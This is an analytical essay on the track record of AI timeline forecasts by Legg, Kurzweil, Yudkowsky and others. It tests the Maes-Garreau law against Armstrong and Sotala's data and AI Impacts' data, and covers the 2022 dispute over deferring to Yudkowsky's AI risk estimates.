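Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who argued with Yudkowsky about friendliness in 2008, gave his forecast as a probability distribution. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was once again leaving it unchanged. He put the most likely year for human-level AI at 2025, with a long tail of later dates that brought the average to 2028. He assumed no nuclear war or similar disaster. In a 2023 interview he still gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

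The year he considered most likely has passed, but this hardly counts against his forecast, because even the most likely year in a spread-out distribution has only a small chance of being right. If 2028 passes too, that would count slightly more, since he gave even odds by then.

Ben Goertzel, the Singularity Institute's former research director, made his forecasts depend on what people chose to do. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", and at other times he said that progress depended on funding for his own approach to AI. No Singularity had occurred by 2016, but Goertzel could answer that nobody had really tried, at least not in the way he recommended, just as Yudkowsky could point out that he never received $100 million a year. In 2024 Goertzel thought human-level AI was plausible between 2027 and 2032.

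A forecast that depends on funding can still be useful to someone deciding whether to provide it. Judging it afterwards requires knowing in advance how much money was enough and what it should have achieved after two or three years. Otherwise no one can tell whether the project failed for lack of money or because the problem was harder than he thought.

### How easily a reader could see a change

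| Author | Forecast | What he did later | What a reader could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 2005 to 2030 | Repeated it and excluded catastrophes | The exclusion is clear, but one has to compare his talks to see his favoured route change |
| Bostrom | A case for 2033 | Gave a probability below 50% in 2008 | When he wrote each addition, but not his earlier probability |
| Kurzweil | 2029 and 2045 | Kept both | That the years are the same, but not whether he is equally sure of them |
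| Legg | Most likely 2025, average 2028 | Reviewed it and left it unchanged | That he had reconsidered it, and with what result |
| Goertzel | 2016 with enough effort | Gave later dates | That the date moved, but not whether he blamed funding or his own estimate |

Bostrom's revisions are the easiest to check because he left the original text in place and dated each addition, so anyone can compare what he wrote in 1998 with what he thought in 2008. Yudkowsky mostly left the notices on his old essays undated and seldom identified the claim he had withdrawn. Readers have to reach the end of Bostrom's paper to see his postscripts, though, and many list 2033 as his prediction without taking the last one into account.

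An unchanged date is harder to interpret than it looks. In 1999, when Kurzweil chose 2029, he expected to wait thirty years. By December 2026 he expected to wait about three. To keep that date, he had to believe that each passing year brought roughly a year's worth of progress. He may have checked this carefully every year or simply repeated a familiar number. Legg's note at the end of 2011 is more informative because it shows that he had considered changing his forecast.

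If 2030 ends without superhuman intelligence or a catastrophe, Vinge will have been wrong by his own standard, since he said this would surprise him. Kurzweil could lose his bet in 2029 and still be right about 2045. Bostrom thought superintelligence by 2033 was less likely than not but wanted people to take the possibility seriously, so his forecast is compatible with either outcome and is the hardest to refute.

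## Kevin Kelly's list of Singularity dates and the test of the pattern

Kurzweil, born in 1948, predicts human-level AI in 2029, when he will be 81. He also hopes that technology will let him live indefinitely. If both come true, that technology will arrive when he is about the age at which many men of his generation die. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, that forecasters habitually place the Singularity just within their own lifetimes because they hope to be there for it. If he was right, the singularitarians' calculations about computing power and software do little to explain why they chose their dates.

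### Maes's talk and Kelly's law

Kelly got the idea from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues wanted to copy their minds into computers, which they thought would make them immortal. They assumed that the first superhuman AI would quickly work out how to do it, so they only had to stay alive until someone built one. Maes collected as many public predictions of such copying as she could, and compared each predicted date with the year the person who made it would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who described her 1993 talk in a book, the years matched in every case. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check this.

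The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed the same hope in predictions about other technologies. Kelly named the "Maes-Garreau point" after Maes and Garreau and defined it as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while its author is still alive. His law was that most favourable predictions about future technology fall on or before that date.

Kelly's law is a much weaker claim than Maes's. A 25-year-old and a 75-year-old who both expect AI in five years satisfy the law equally well, but only the older forecaster has put it near the end of an expected lifespan. Anyone who expects a technology soon will usually satisfy the law, whatever their reason.

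With a researcher's help, Kelly gathered all the Singularity predictions he could find, along with the forecasters' birth dates. The Singularity was due before the forecaster's death in half the cases, which is less than "most". Kelly reached even that share only by assuming that everyone would live to 100, whereas Maes had used 70. He used a third lifespan, 80, for baby boomers, whom he described as born in about 1950. That would put their Maes-Garreau point in about 2030, but he put it at 2040, which was also the average predicted date for the Singularity. By his own figures, the match he found telling was therefore about ten years off.

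Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they set their predictions in a future they can picture. This explanation doesn't depend on a wish for immortality. It would apply to someone who dreads AI as much as to someone who longs for it, so finding the pattern wouldn't by itself show that the forecasters were thinking wishfully.

### The entries for Hoggard, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

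Kelly published the list as a chart and gave no references for the dates. Three of them had already passed by 2007: 2001 for Nick Hoggard, 2004 for Bostrom and 2005 for Yudkowsky. Readers would naturally take these for failed predictions, but the chart doesn't show whether 2001 was the year Hoggard expected, the early end of a range or something else. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's dates do appear in their writings, but with a different meaning from the one the chart suggests.

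Bostrom gave 2004 only as the earliest year in which a supercomputer might match the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power. He expected the software to take longer, so his paper doesn't predict a Singularity in 2004, even on the most optimistic reading. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* also treats hardware and software separately. In it, he expected supercomputers to reach even the high estimate before 2019, but wrote that this "leaves the software problem", which was harder to analyse.

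Yudkowsky's 2005 could have come from either of two places. It was the date by which he wanted to finish, and he had called the *Plan* an "interventionist timeline", meaning that he was describing how to change the future rather than projecting it. It was also the early end of his forecast range of 2005 to 2020. In a passage that a reader of Kelly's list later found online, Yudkowsky said he had started from his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moved both ends outward until an earlier or later Singularity seemed unlikely. So if Kelly's researcher used the range, the chart gives as Yudkowsky's expected date a year he chose because he thought the Singularity probably would not have happened by then.

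Kelly's researcher doesn't seem to have consistently used the early end of forecasters' ranges. The list gives 2070 for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, although he had also given a range of 5 to 500 years. Using the low end, as the researcher did for Yudkowsky, would have made Minsky one of the most optimistic people on the list. Kurzweil's entry is 2045, but the 2029 date for him in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* is closer to what the other forecasters meant. He also expected life-extending technology before 2045, so the date he would have to survive until is earlier.

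These errors have little effect on Kelly's law. Bostrom was born in 1973 and Yudkowsky in 1979, so both would be well under 100 in 2004, 2020 or 2033, and any of those dates would count as within their lifetimes. The errors matter more to the suspicion that forecasters date the Singularity just before they expect to die. Yudkowsky is a counterexample whether one uses the chart, which has him expecting the Singularity at about 25, or his real guess, which puts it between his late twenties and his mid-thirties.

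The errors are most unfair to the men's reputations, because they present a hardware estimate and the early end of a range as two failed predictions of the Singularity. Yudkowsky did make a forecast that failed, but it isn't the one on Kelly's list.

Kelly's list also probably makes near dates, the ones that fall within a lifetime, look more common than they are. A search for predictions of the "Singularity" misses people who expected smarter-than-human machines but used other words, and someone who thinks such machines are two centuries away is less likely to publish a date at all.

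### How Armstrong and Sotala tested it

The first systematic test came five years later in *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature for them. Of these, 95 could be read as giving a date for human-level AI. The rest were other kinds of claims, such as philosophical arguments that AI is impossible.

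Kaj Sotala was affiliated with the Institute, which paid for this work. The Institute had an interest in the result because it had predicted in 2001 that its own AI would probably pass the human level around 2008 or 2010. A finding that everyone forecasts AI badly would make that failure look more ordinary, but it would also undermine any claim by the Institute to know better. The researchers also put the data online, where others could recheck it.

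Few of the 95 authors had named a year and given it a 50% chance, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date. If an author gave a year even odds, Armstrong used that year. For a range he took the midpoint, rounded down, and for a survey he took the median expert's answer. When someone predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it, since the list had roughly equal numbers of each. He judged case by case whether a phrase like "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

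The rule for reducing a forecast to a single date can matter as much as what the forecaster believed. Armstrong's rule turns Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020 into 2012. Kelly's list gives 2005 for Yudkowsky, and Boys Who Cried AI, which quotes the Institute's 2001 forecast in full, lists it under 2010. Yudkowsky himself mentioned 2008 most often. Armstrong's rule is the fairest of the three, because he applied it to everyone and did not consistently favour early or late dates.

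To test the lifetime pattern, Armstrong and Sotala used the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the author would live. They subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI, so a result of zero would fit the pattern perfectly. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, were within five years of zero. In an earlier blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong had reported 6 out of 37, or 16%. If predictions were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death, about 18% would fall within five years of it by chance.

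They concluded that the data did not support the law. This is probably right, but the result depends partly on the width of the band. Sotala published the 37 differences behind the earlier figure, which he calculated by assuming people live to 80. Of these, 14 are within ten years of zero, while the 21-year bands on either side contain only six and five. That looks like a cluster around the expected year of death, and a defender of Maes could cite it.

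The cluster could also arise if most forecasters are middle-aged or older and most of them say that AI is "about twenty years" away. A 60-year-old who says this has predicted AI for the age of 80, near the end of life, without necessarily thinking about death. The same habit would lead a 30-year-old to predict AI for the age of 50, about thirty years too early to fit the pattern. Checking whether older forecasters predict AI sooner than younger ones would distinguish this habit from wishful thinking.

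Sotala also counted how many people expected to live to see AI, which is closer to Kelly's version of the law. At a life expectancy of 80, this was true of 31 out of 65 predictions. The count was tilted slightly against the law because it included some authors of unknown age whose dates were so distant that they would obviously be dead. The assumed lifespan affects the result more. Among the 37 predictions for which Sotala listed exact differences, 18 fall no later than the expected year of death if people live to 80, and up to 27 do if they live to 100, as Kelly assumed. Because the result depends so much on the assumed lifespan, it is a weak test of the forecasters' motives.

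### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. They counted people who worked in fields such as AI research or software as experts, and journalists, writers and amateurs as non-experts. AI was between 16 and 25 years away in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The two groups' predictions had almost the same distribution.

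Forecasters may favor this range because it suits their careers. Someone who says AI is twenty years off can claim to be working on something that will matter soon, but will probably have retired before anyone can prove the date wrong. The evidence for this motive is indirect, since a person might also say twenty years for honest reasons. About a third of experts gave dates in this range, which is a cluster but falls short of a consensus, and experts' dates often differed by fifty years.

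The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest. Armstrong thought it very unlikely that well-informed modern experts would produce the same distribution as earlier ones who were wrong. The comparison is limited because the sample of failed predictions is small and includes no very distant dates. Armstrong explained that nobody in the collection looked more than fifty years ahead before the 1990s, because early sceptics tended to call AI impossible and so gave no date.

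He and Sotala had expected experts to do badly at forecasting human-level AI. Research on expertise finds that people judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody had built a human-level AI, so forecasters had no such practice.

They also distinguished progress through "grind", or large amounts of work and money, from progress that requires a new insight. Project managers can estimate grind reasonably well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. A forecast that AI will arrive once computers match the brain assumes that only grind remains, so it needs an argument that no insight is missing. Such forecasts often lacked this argument, including Yudkowsky's in 1996. In 2001 he supplied one by claiming that he had already had the insight.

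*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the findings on dates and added case studies, which give another reason not to rely on credentials. AI began as a field at the 1956 Dartmouth conference. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the work of the researchers who planned it, was right about much more than they were, even though by every reasonable standard they should have been the more reliable forecasters.

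### What AI Impacts found in the same data

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, later cleaned up the Institute's collection. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group removed duplicates, survey results, predictions that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. The group also removed some entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way, and added others it knew of. These changes reduced the collection from 95 predictions to 65 but left the median date under Armstrong's rule unchanged at 2030.

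They also interpreted the statements differently, recording the latest year by which a person implied AI was still less likely than not to have arrived, and the earliest year by which the person implied it was more likely than not. This avoids exaggerating the difference between similar predictions. People who say AI will come "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably have similar dates in mind, but taking the midpoint of the second prediction would put them fifty years apart. The new medians were 2033 and 2037.

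Their most useful check compared each person's age with the number of years that person expected to wait for AI. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive when they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a 70-year-old a wait of ten, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero. The data contain some extremely distant predictions, which could hide a real effect, but a strong tendency to predict AI just before death should still have been visible. The cluster in Sotala's figures is therefore probably a coincidence, produced by middle-aged forecasters who predicted AI in about twenty years.

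It is less clear how much this refutes. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* calls the law "not true", but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* is more careful and concludes only that it probably doesn't hold for human-level AI. The wish to escape death could still distort predicted dates for uploading or a Singularity, since either might directly save the forecaster, while human-level AI might not. Maes had asked about uploading, and nobody has repeated her comparison with data that others can check, so her observation is neither confirmed nor refuted.

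The reanalysis also tested a reader's objection to Armstrong's post, that people who expect AI soon are more likely to talk about it in public. Surveys, which include people who might otherwise keep quiet, produced later dates in about half of the comparisons, by roughly a decade overall. With the survey results removed, AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 had similar horizons. The six oldest predictions, from before 1980, were unusually optimistic. All had horizons below the median of thirty years, which would happen by chance one time in 64.

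Muehlhauser (2016) investigated for Open Philanthropy whether patterns in past forecasts should change present ones. On these data, forecasters have little reason to correct for a predictor's age. They have much stronger reason to widen their range of dates, because people with similar knowledge gave such different ones.

### How the singularitarians compare

The table applies the same two checks to the forecasters in the earlier sections: how far ahead they predicted, and how old they would be in the predicted year. It uses the midpoint of Vinge's range and the middle of the peak years in Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast.

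| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date | Years ahead | Age reached that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | 2017 | 24 | 73 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2025 | 29 | 46 |
| Yudkowsky | 1997 | 2008 | 11 | 29 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | 30 | 81 |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 2009 | 8 | 30 |
| Goertzel, with enough effort | 2006 | 2016 | 10 | 50 |
| Legg | 2011 | 2028 | 17 | About 54 |

Only Kurzweil's date falls within five years of when he turns 80. Vinge's falls seven years before he reaches that age, and the younger men's fall decades before they do. The hope of personal rescue did exist in this circle. Jim Fehlinger compared Yudkowsky's dates with his own age, but he was a reader, not a forecaster. Yudkowsky was young enough that even 2050 would have been well within his lifetime, yet he called that date absurd, so a wish to survive doesn't explain why he preferred 2008.

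Vinge, Kurzweil, Legg and the 17-year-old Yudkowsky all gave ordinary horizons of 17 to 30 years. The unusually short ones came from Yudkowsky after 1996 and from Goertzel in 2006. By 2001 Yudkowsky was planning to build the AI himself, and by 2006 so was Goertzel. However, Yudkowsky had already named 2008 as his date in 1997, when he had no design. The AI developer Peter Voss, also on AI Impacts' list, similarly predicted in 2007 that AI would arrive in less than ten years and probably less than five, because he thought other researchers were taking needlessly difficult routes and that shortcuts existed.

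The larger collection shows a milder form of this. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2030 for the six futurists, 2033 for the 13 people working specifically on general AI, and 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers. Some of the difference between the two groups of researchers is probably due to self-selection, since someone who thinks general AI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career on it. The singularitarians were therefore near the optimistic end of the field, but so were many others.

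Short horizons have since become much more common. By 2025 the combined estimates on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold were close to those of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. In 2026 one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters had a median of mid-2028 for their milestone, about two years away. So forecasters have not always said "twenty years", and many of them would now consider an eight-year horizon, exceptional in 2001, cautious.

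Yudkowsky differed from other forecasters most clearly in how narrow his range was. In October 2001 he assigned 90% of the probability to the fifteen years from 2005 to 2020, while experts in the Institute's own collection commonly disagreed by fifty years.

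## The dispute over Yudkowsky's track record

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote in a blog post that humanity had almost no chance of surviving AI, and proposed that people at least try to "die with dignity". The post contained few new arguments, and Ben Garfinkel thought it alarmed many readers mainly because Yudkowsky had written it. Garfinkel responded in June with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which used Yudkowsky's early forecasts to judge how much people should trust his current one.

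Deferring to someone means moving your estimate towards theirs because they hold it, whether or not you have followed their reasons. Garfinkel thinks newcomers have to do this to some extent. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments and took the risk seriously himself. But he argued that Yudkowsky should get no more deference on the probability of disaster than anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time thinking about AI risk. Yudkowsky put that probability close to 100%, while Garfinkel put it at a few per cent this century. Garfinkel warned that people who adopt a number that is far too high will neglect other dangers, live in needless dread and look like a cult to outsiders.

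### The examples and the quotations

Garfinkel gave six examples, which he acknowledged were cherry-picked. He regarded two as clear misses: Yudkowsky's expectation that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and kill everyone by default, and his forecast that the Singularity Institute would build a smarter-than-human AI around 2008 or 2010. He called three others disputable. These were Yudkowsky's confidence in 2008 that AI would take off suddenly with little computing power, his estimate in the early 2010s of a roughly 50% chance of doom, and his use of "coherence arguments" a few years later. The sixth was that, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the misses into account.

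For the nanotechnology example, Garfinkel quotes an essay in which Yudkowsky guesses "no later than 2010" and writes of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse". Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, objected in the comments that the second phrase might mean only that somebody would misuse the technology, not that humanity would go extinct. In early 1999, Yudkowsky sent the Extropians list a message that supports Garfinkel's reading. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", and expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. The satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* reproduces the message at length.

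Garfinkel left out the sentence after the Institute's forecast, in which the Institute called it "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". The omission makes a conditional forecast look unconditional. Garfinkel also dates the forecast to 2001, but the satirist cites a copy of the Institute's page archived on 17 October 2000, when Yudkowsky was 21. Bensinger found the original much more hedged than Garfinkel's summary, but still thought it "very dumb" to have expected the Institute's first untested idea to work.

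Garfinkel writes that in the 2008 debate Yudkowsky suggested economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson had brought up that figure, and Yudkowsky began his answer by saying it "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel prints this answer in a footnote and argues that even ten orders of magnitude would be an extreme prediction. That argument is fair, but readers who skip the footnote will think the figure came from Yudkowsky.

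Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, made a similar mistake in defending Yudkowsky. He cited Paul Christiano as having said that Hanson's predictions in the debate looked particularly bad. Christiano replied that he had said this only about Hanson's timelines, and that he thought the world looked more like Hanson's picture on whether progress would be gradual and widely shared. Habryka then corrected his comment.

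The coherence arguments start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single score. Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind central to an introductory talk on AI risk in 2016. Garfinkel thought critics, including the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, had since shown that it implies little about real AI systems. Shah then explained that he rejected only the reasoning that an intelligent AI must be consistent, will therefore look like a maximiser, and will therefore seek power. He had more sympathy for the argument that people build AIs to achieve things and will therefore probably give them goals, which might be bad. Garfinkel later said he might remove this example.

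### From an old error to a present estimate

A mistake about nanotechnology in 1999 has no direct bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but Garfinkel infers from such mistakes that Yudkowsky tends to hold dramatic views with too much confidence, and he assumes that Yudkowsky still does. Yudkowsky's present claim about AI is also dramatic and very confident, so on Garfinkel's argument, readers should suspect that some of this confidence comes from the tendency rather than the evidence.

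The cherry-picking weakens the first of these inferences. One commenter imagined hiring an investigator to find every bad thing ever done by Alice, a woman famous for her goodness. The investigator would certainly find some, but if they were milder than you expected, you should think better of Alice than before. Suppose, for illustration, that a search like Garfinkel's would find two clear misses for 90% of overconfident writers with long public records and for 60% of careful ones. Finding two would then multiply the odds that Yudkowsky is overconfident by only 1.5. If the search would find two for just 10% of careful writers, finding them would multiply the odds by nine.

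Garfinkel later described how he chose his examples. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. When writing, he used the first examples he thought of. He then realised he couldn't show that they were typical, so he dropped that claim and labelled them cherry-picked. His account is candid, but readers can't tell from it which of the two invented cases is closer to the truth.

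It is also unclear whether the tendency has lasted. Habryka pointed out that both clear misses come from the same very early stage of Yudkowsky's career. Bensinger suspected that between 2010 and 2014 Yudkowsky expected AI later than most others who worried about it, and recalled that Yudkowsky had expected AI to master Go later than the researcher Carl Shulman expected. Yudkowsky's lost bet on AlphaGo fits this. So he does not seem to have kept expecting every technology too soon. Garfinkel's argument, however, depends on Yudkowsky being overconfident, which is a separate fault, and several commenters who otherwise disagreed with Garfinkel also called Yudkowsky overconfident.

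Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast failed because nobody built the technology. This failure is therefore strong evidence against his dates, but much weaker evidence against his view of what such a technology would do, which Bensinger still thought was correct.

One commenter argued that nobody should count humanity's survival against someone who predicted extinction, because if he had been right there would be no one left to notice. Another asked readers to imagine that a friend, Eli, says a device across the room is a bomb with an even chance of going off each minute, and that twelve hours later they are both still alive. If Eli was right, the chance of that was one in 2⁷²⁰, so the commenter said they should conclude that he was wrong. The first commenter conceded the point, though he still thought it odd to hold against Yudkowsky a belief that he could never have won money on. Caplan's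 bet avoids this problem by paying the pessimist in advance.

### The youth defence

Habryka compared citing the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's old high-school essays. He wrote that in high school he had believed any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. He was sure he could find worse opinions from the youth of every leading figure in effective altruism, the movement whose forum carried the essay on Yudkowsky. He argued that critics could quote Yudkowsky's early opinions only because Yudkowsky had been virtuous enough to write them down.

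When another commenter objected that a 20-year-old isn't in high school, Habryka explained that he himself had been at school in Germany until 19. Yudkowsky's age also depends on the text in question. He was 17 when he first published the essay Garfinkel quotes on nanotechnology, 19 when he gave humanity a 30% chance, 21 when the Institute's forecast was online and 22 when he called a Singularity in 2050 absurd. By 21, he was helping to run a nonprofit that asked the public for money on the basis of such views.

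Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice in the essay and didn't accept the comparison. He argued that a student who writes a bad essay about nuclear power has usually picked up the opinion somewhere and soon forgets it. Yudkowsky had thought a lot before reaching the unusual view that a new technology would probably kill everyone within about a decade, and he then helped found an organisation and spent years of his life on it. Garfinkel also thought the old belief was strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one, which made it far more relevant than a random youthful error.

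Bensinger took the opposite view of the same facts. If two teenagers are equally sure the world is about to end and only one acts on that belief, he thinks worse of the one who does nothing. This is a reasonable judgement of character, but Garfinkel was asking how likely Yudkowsky's next alarming belief is to be true, and acting bravely on a false belief doesn't make a person's next belief more accurate.

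The disavowals are a better defence, though Habryka overstated them. He wrote that Yudkowsky had openly admitted his early predictions were wrong and had disowned his pre-2002 views dozens of times. Garfinkel had mentioned the blanket disavowal in his essay, but argued that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes explained why Yudkowsky had been slow to worry about AI and didn't address his failed forecasts. The 2008 posts support Garfinkel, since they never mention the forecast for that year. Another commenter added that people can't remove a bad prediction from their record the way they can disown an opinion.

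Habryka answered that it matters whether someone has learned from a mistake. He argued that a forecaster who says he was unlucky and would make the same prediction again deserves less trust than one who has changed his methods. Garfinkel agreed that this was the question. He had looked for a post in which Yudkowsky explained what his years of expecting death by nanotechnology had taught him about forecasting death by AI. He hadn't found one, but admitted he could have missed it.

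### Yudkowsky's earlier answer

According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky had no time to check the essay before it appeared. The closest thing to a reply from him is an earlier piece, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, dated 1 December 2021. In this imaginary dialogue about forecasts based on the brain, Yudkowsky (2021) discussed the predictions of "a certain teenaged futurist", meaning himself. Habryka quoted the passage to Garfinkel and read it as a straightforward admission that Yudkowsky had been really wrong.

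Garfinkel's sixth example was too strong, because Yudkowsky had publicly, if unwillingly, acknowledged at least some of the misses. Yudkowsky wrote that he disliked the "Argument From Reckless Youth", his name for using one's own past mistake to show that nobody else can do better. That is a bad argument, but Garfinkel made a different one, using Yudkowsky's mistakes to judge Yudkowsky himself.

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky also argues that his teenage self's "deliberate contempt for pretended dignity" was an advantage, because it made him wrong in a way he couldn't help noticing. A more cautious person, he says, might have hidden the same bad reasoning behind a wide, respectable range of dates and never found out. He is right that a precise forecast can teach its author more than a vague one, but the author still has to go back and examine it, and Yudkowsky didn't do so in print until 2021.

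Yudkowsky excuses his younger self for giving no probabilities in 1999, joking that he hadn't yet told the forerunners of effective altruism to do so. One commenter replied that Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996. Habryka accepted this as a reason to give Yudkowsky less credit for the practice. The 1999 message also weakens the excuse. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky quotes its dates for AI and nanotechnological war but omits the sentence just before them, where he gave humanity a 30% chance of survival. He was clearly willing to put numbers on the future, though a single probability of survival isn't a probability distribution over dates. The number he omitted is also the one most like his present estimate.

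Elsewhere in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky tells people who repeat Moravec's reasoning about the brain that an old failure stays relevant if the new argument contains nearly the same mistake. By that rule, his own failed date for nanotechnology is little evidence about his case against AI, which no longer depends on a date. His old certainty that a technology would kill nearly everyone unless a small group acted in time is more relevant, because he has expressed much the same certainty about AI.

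### Whether a pioneer has earned deference

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote the most forceful reply to Garfinkel, calling the essay's main claim transparently false. He argued that people with cleaner records than Yudkowsky's mostly have them because they never made any large claims, often because they couldn't have come up with the early insights themselves. He wrote that anyone who contributes to a new field has to accept a mixed track record.

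Counting only errors does favour people who make few claims. A researcher who makes twenty bold claims and gets fourteen right has six failures for a critic to collect, while a colleague who makes two such claims and gets one right has a single failure, despite a lower success rate. A fair comparison would also count successes, which Garfinkel had deliberately left out.

Defenders most often credit Yudkowsky with worrying about AI long before others did. The writer Gwern Branwen, who had followed his work on the SL4 list since about 2003, recalled that even there many people assumed any AI would automatically be friendly. Branwen also argued that the organisations whose researchers now disagree with Yudkowsky wouldn't exist without him. Another commenter compared Yudkowsky to the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrongly predicted that the Nazis would win the coming war but foresaw the atomic bomb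 years before other people did.

Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky deserved credit for this but doubted that it made his probabilities reliable. He argued that people can be early because they are overconfident, and that pioneers may grow attached to their theories. He imagined someone who announced in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates, though not nearly to 50%. This brought them closer to the earlier estimate but doesn't show that there were good enough grounds for it.

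Garfinkel also set aside Yudkowsky's influence on the world. He thought that if Yudkowsky had published none of his writing, and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads, we should trust his estimates exactly as much as we do now. One commenter disagreed, arguing that when someone's work turns out to do a lot of good, that is some evidence that he was right about what was important. This is true, but knowing what is important is different from knowing how likely it is.

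Other people deserve some of the credit too. A commenter found a December 1998 exchange on the Extropians list in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligence choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that a mind could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally, which was close to the view Yudkowsky later adopted and became known for.

A later commenter defended the forecasts themselves. In 1999 Yudkowsky named 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass humans, so the commenter reasoned that he had presumably given the 2020s about a 30% chance, when almost everyone else would have said zero or one percent. If such an AI arrives this decade, the commenter argued, he was closer than they were. But the 30% was a guess, and in October 2001 Yudkowsky gave all the years after 2020 combined less than 5%. Clemmensen had just put most mainstream projections between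 2020 and 2050, and someone who spread their expectations evenly over that range would have given the 2020s about 33%. If AI passes the human level before 2030, Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast will have been better than those of people who dismissed the whole idea, but much worse than those of the mainstream forecasters he criticised for looking too far ahead.

### Whether the exact probability matters

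Ngo's deeper objection was that Garfinkel had misunderstood the purpose of deference. Ngo argued that so many ideas about the future are possible that the hard part is knowing which ones to take seriously, and original thinkers help with that. If Yudkowsky's probabilities for his main claims were twice what they should be, that would be a terrible error by the usual measures of forecasting. But someone deciding whether to fund a project faces so many larger uncertainties that halving one probability would rarely change the decision.

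Shah replied that this is a researcher's point of view, and that people who have to divide money between causes or choose what to teach newcomers need the probabilities. His clearest example is work to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity. If AI is going to kill everyone anyway, preventing that pandemic achieves nothing lasting, so the value of the work is proportional to the chance of surviving AI. The work keeps only one ten-thousandth of its value if the chance of doom is 99.99%, but more than half if the chance is below 50%.

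Shah acknowledged that the 99.99% figure was hearsay. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was less extreme. Another commenter put it at around 95% and explained that the higher figure assumed no "miracles", meaning that none of Yudkowsky's claims turned out to be too pessimistic. Even at 95%, work on pandemics would keep only a twentieth of its value, which would greatly change how a funder allocates its budget.

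Ngo agreed with Shah that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's literal probabilities. But he thought it was a mistake to borrow an expert's answers one question at a time, because the answers depend on one another. Yudkowsky thinks AI is overwhelmingly important and that money can do little about it, so a funder who accepts only the first belief will act in ways Yudkowsky wouldn't recommend. Ngo proposed treating each expert's outlook as a whole, giving each a share of influence, and imagining their representatives bargaining. Yudkowsky's representatives would then get their way on a few matters they care about most, such as part of the curriculum for promising researchers, and would leave the pandemic budget to others.

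Shah accepted that this was a reasonable way to defer, but noted that someone still has to set the shares. Raising Yudkowsky's share from 10% to 20% would send twice as many newcomers to work on the problems he considers important. Garfinkel's essay concerned how large that share should be.

Suppose a funder averages two estimates of the chance of doom, Yudkowsky's supposed 99.99% and 10% from everyone else. Without Yudkowsky's estimate, the chance of survival is 90%. If his estimate gets a tenth of the weight, the chance of survival falls to 81%, and pandemic work loses little of its value. If it gets half the weight, the chance falls to 45%, and if the funder believes him completely, it falls to 0.01%. An extreme estimate therefore has most of its effect, good or bad, on people who trust one person almost completely, and Garfinkel was worried about those readers.

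### Garfinkel's second thoughts

In a comment after the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't adequately supported his main conclusion. Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments, which are reasons to defer to him. Garfinkel had claimed that the misses in Yudkowsky's track record at least offset these reasons, but he hadn't shown how he weighed them. He said he should either have defended that claim or presented the essay as "some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's risk estimates."

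He also narrowed his claim about takeoff. He meant that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough grounds to be highly confident of a fast takeoff, since people later published arguments for a slow one that changed a number of minds. He did not mean that the field now rejects a fast takeoff.

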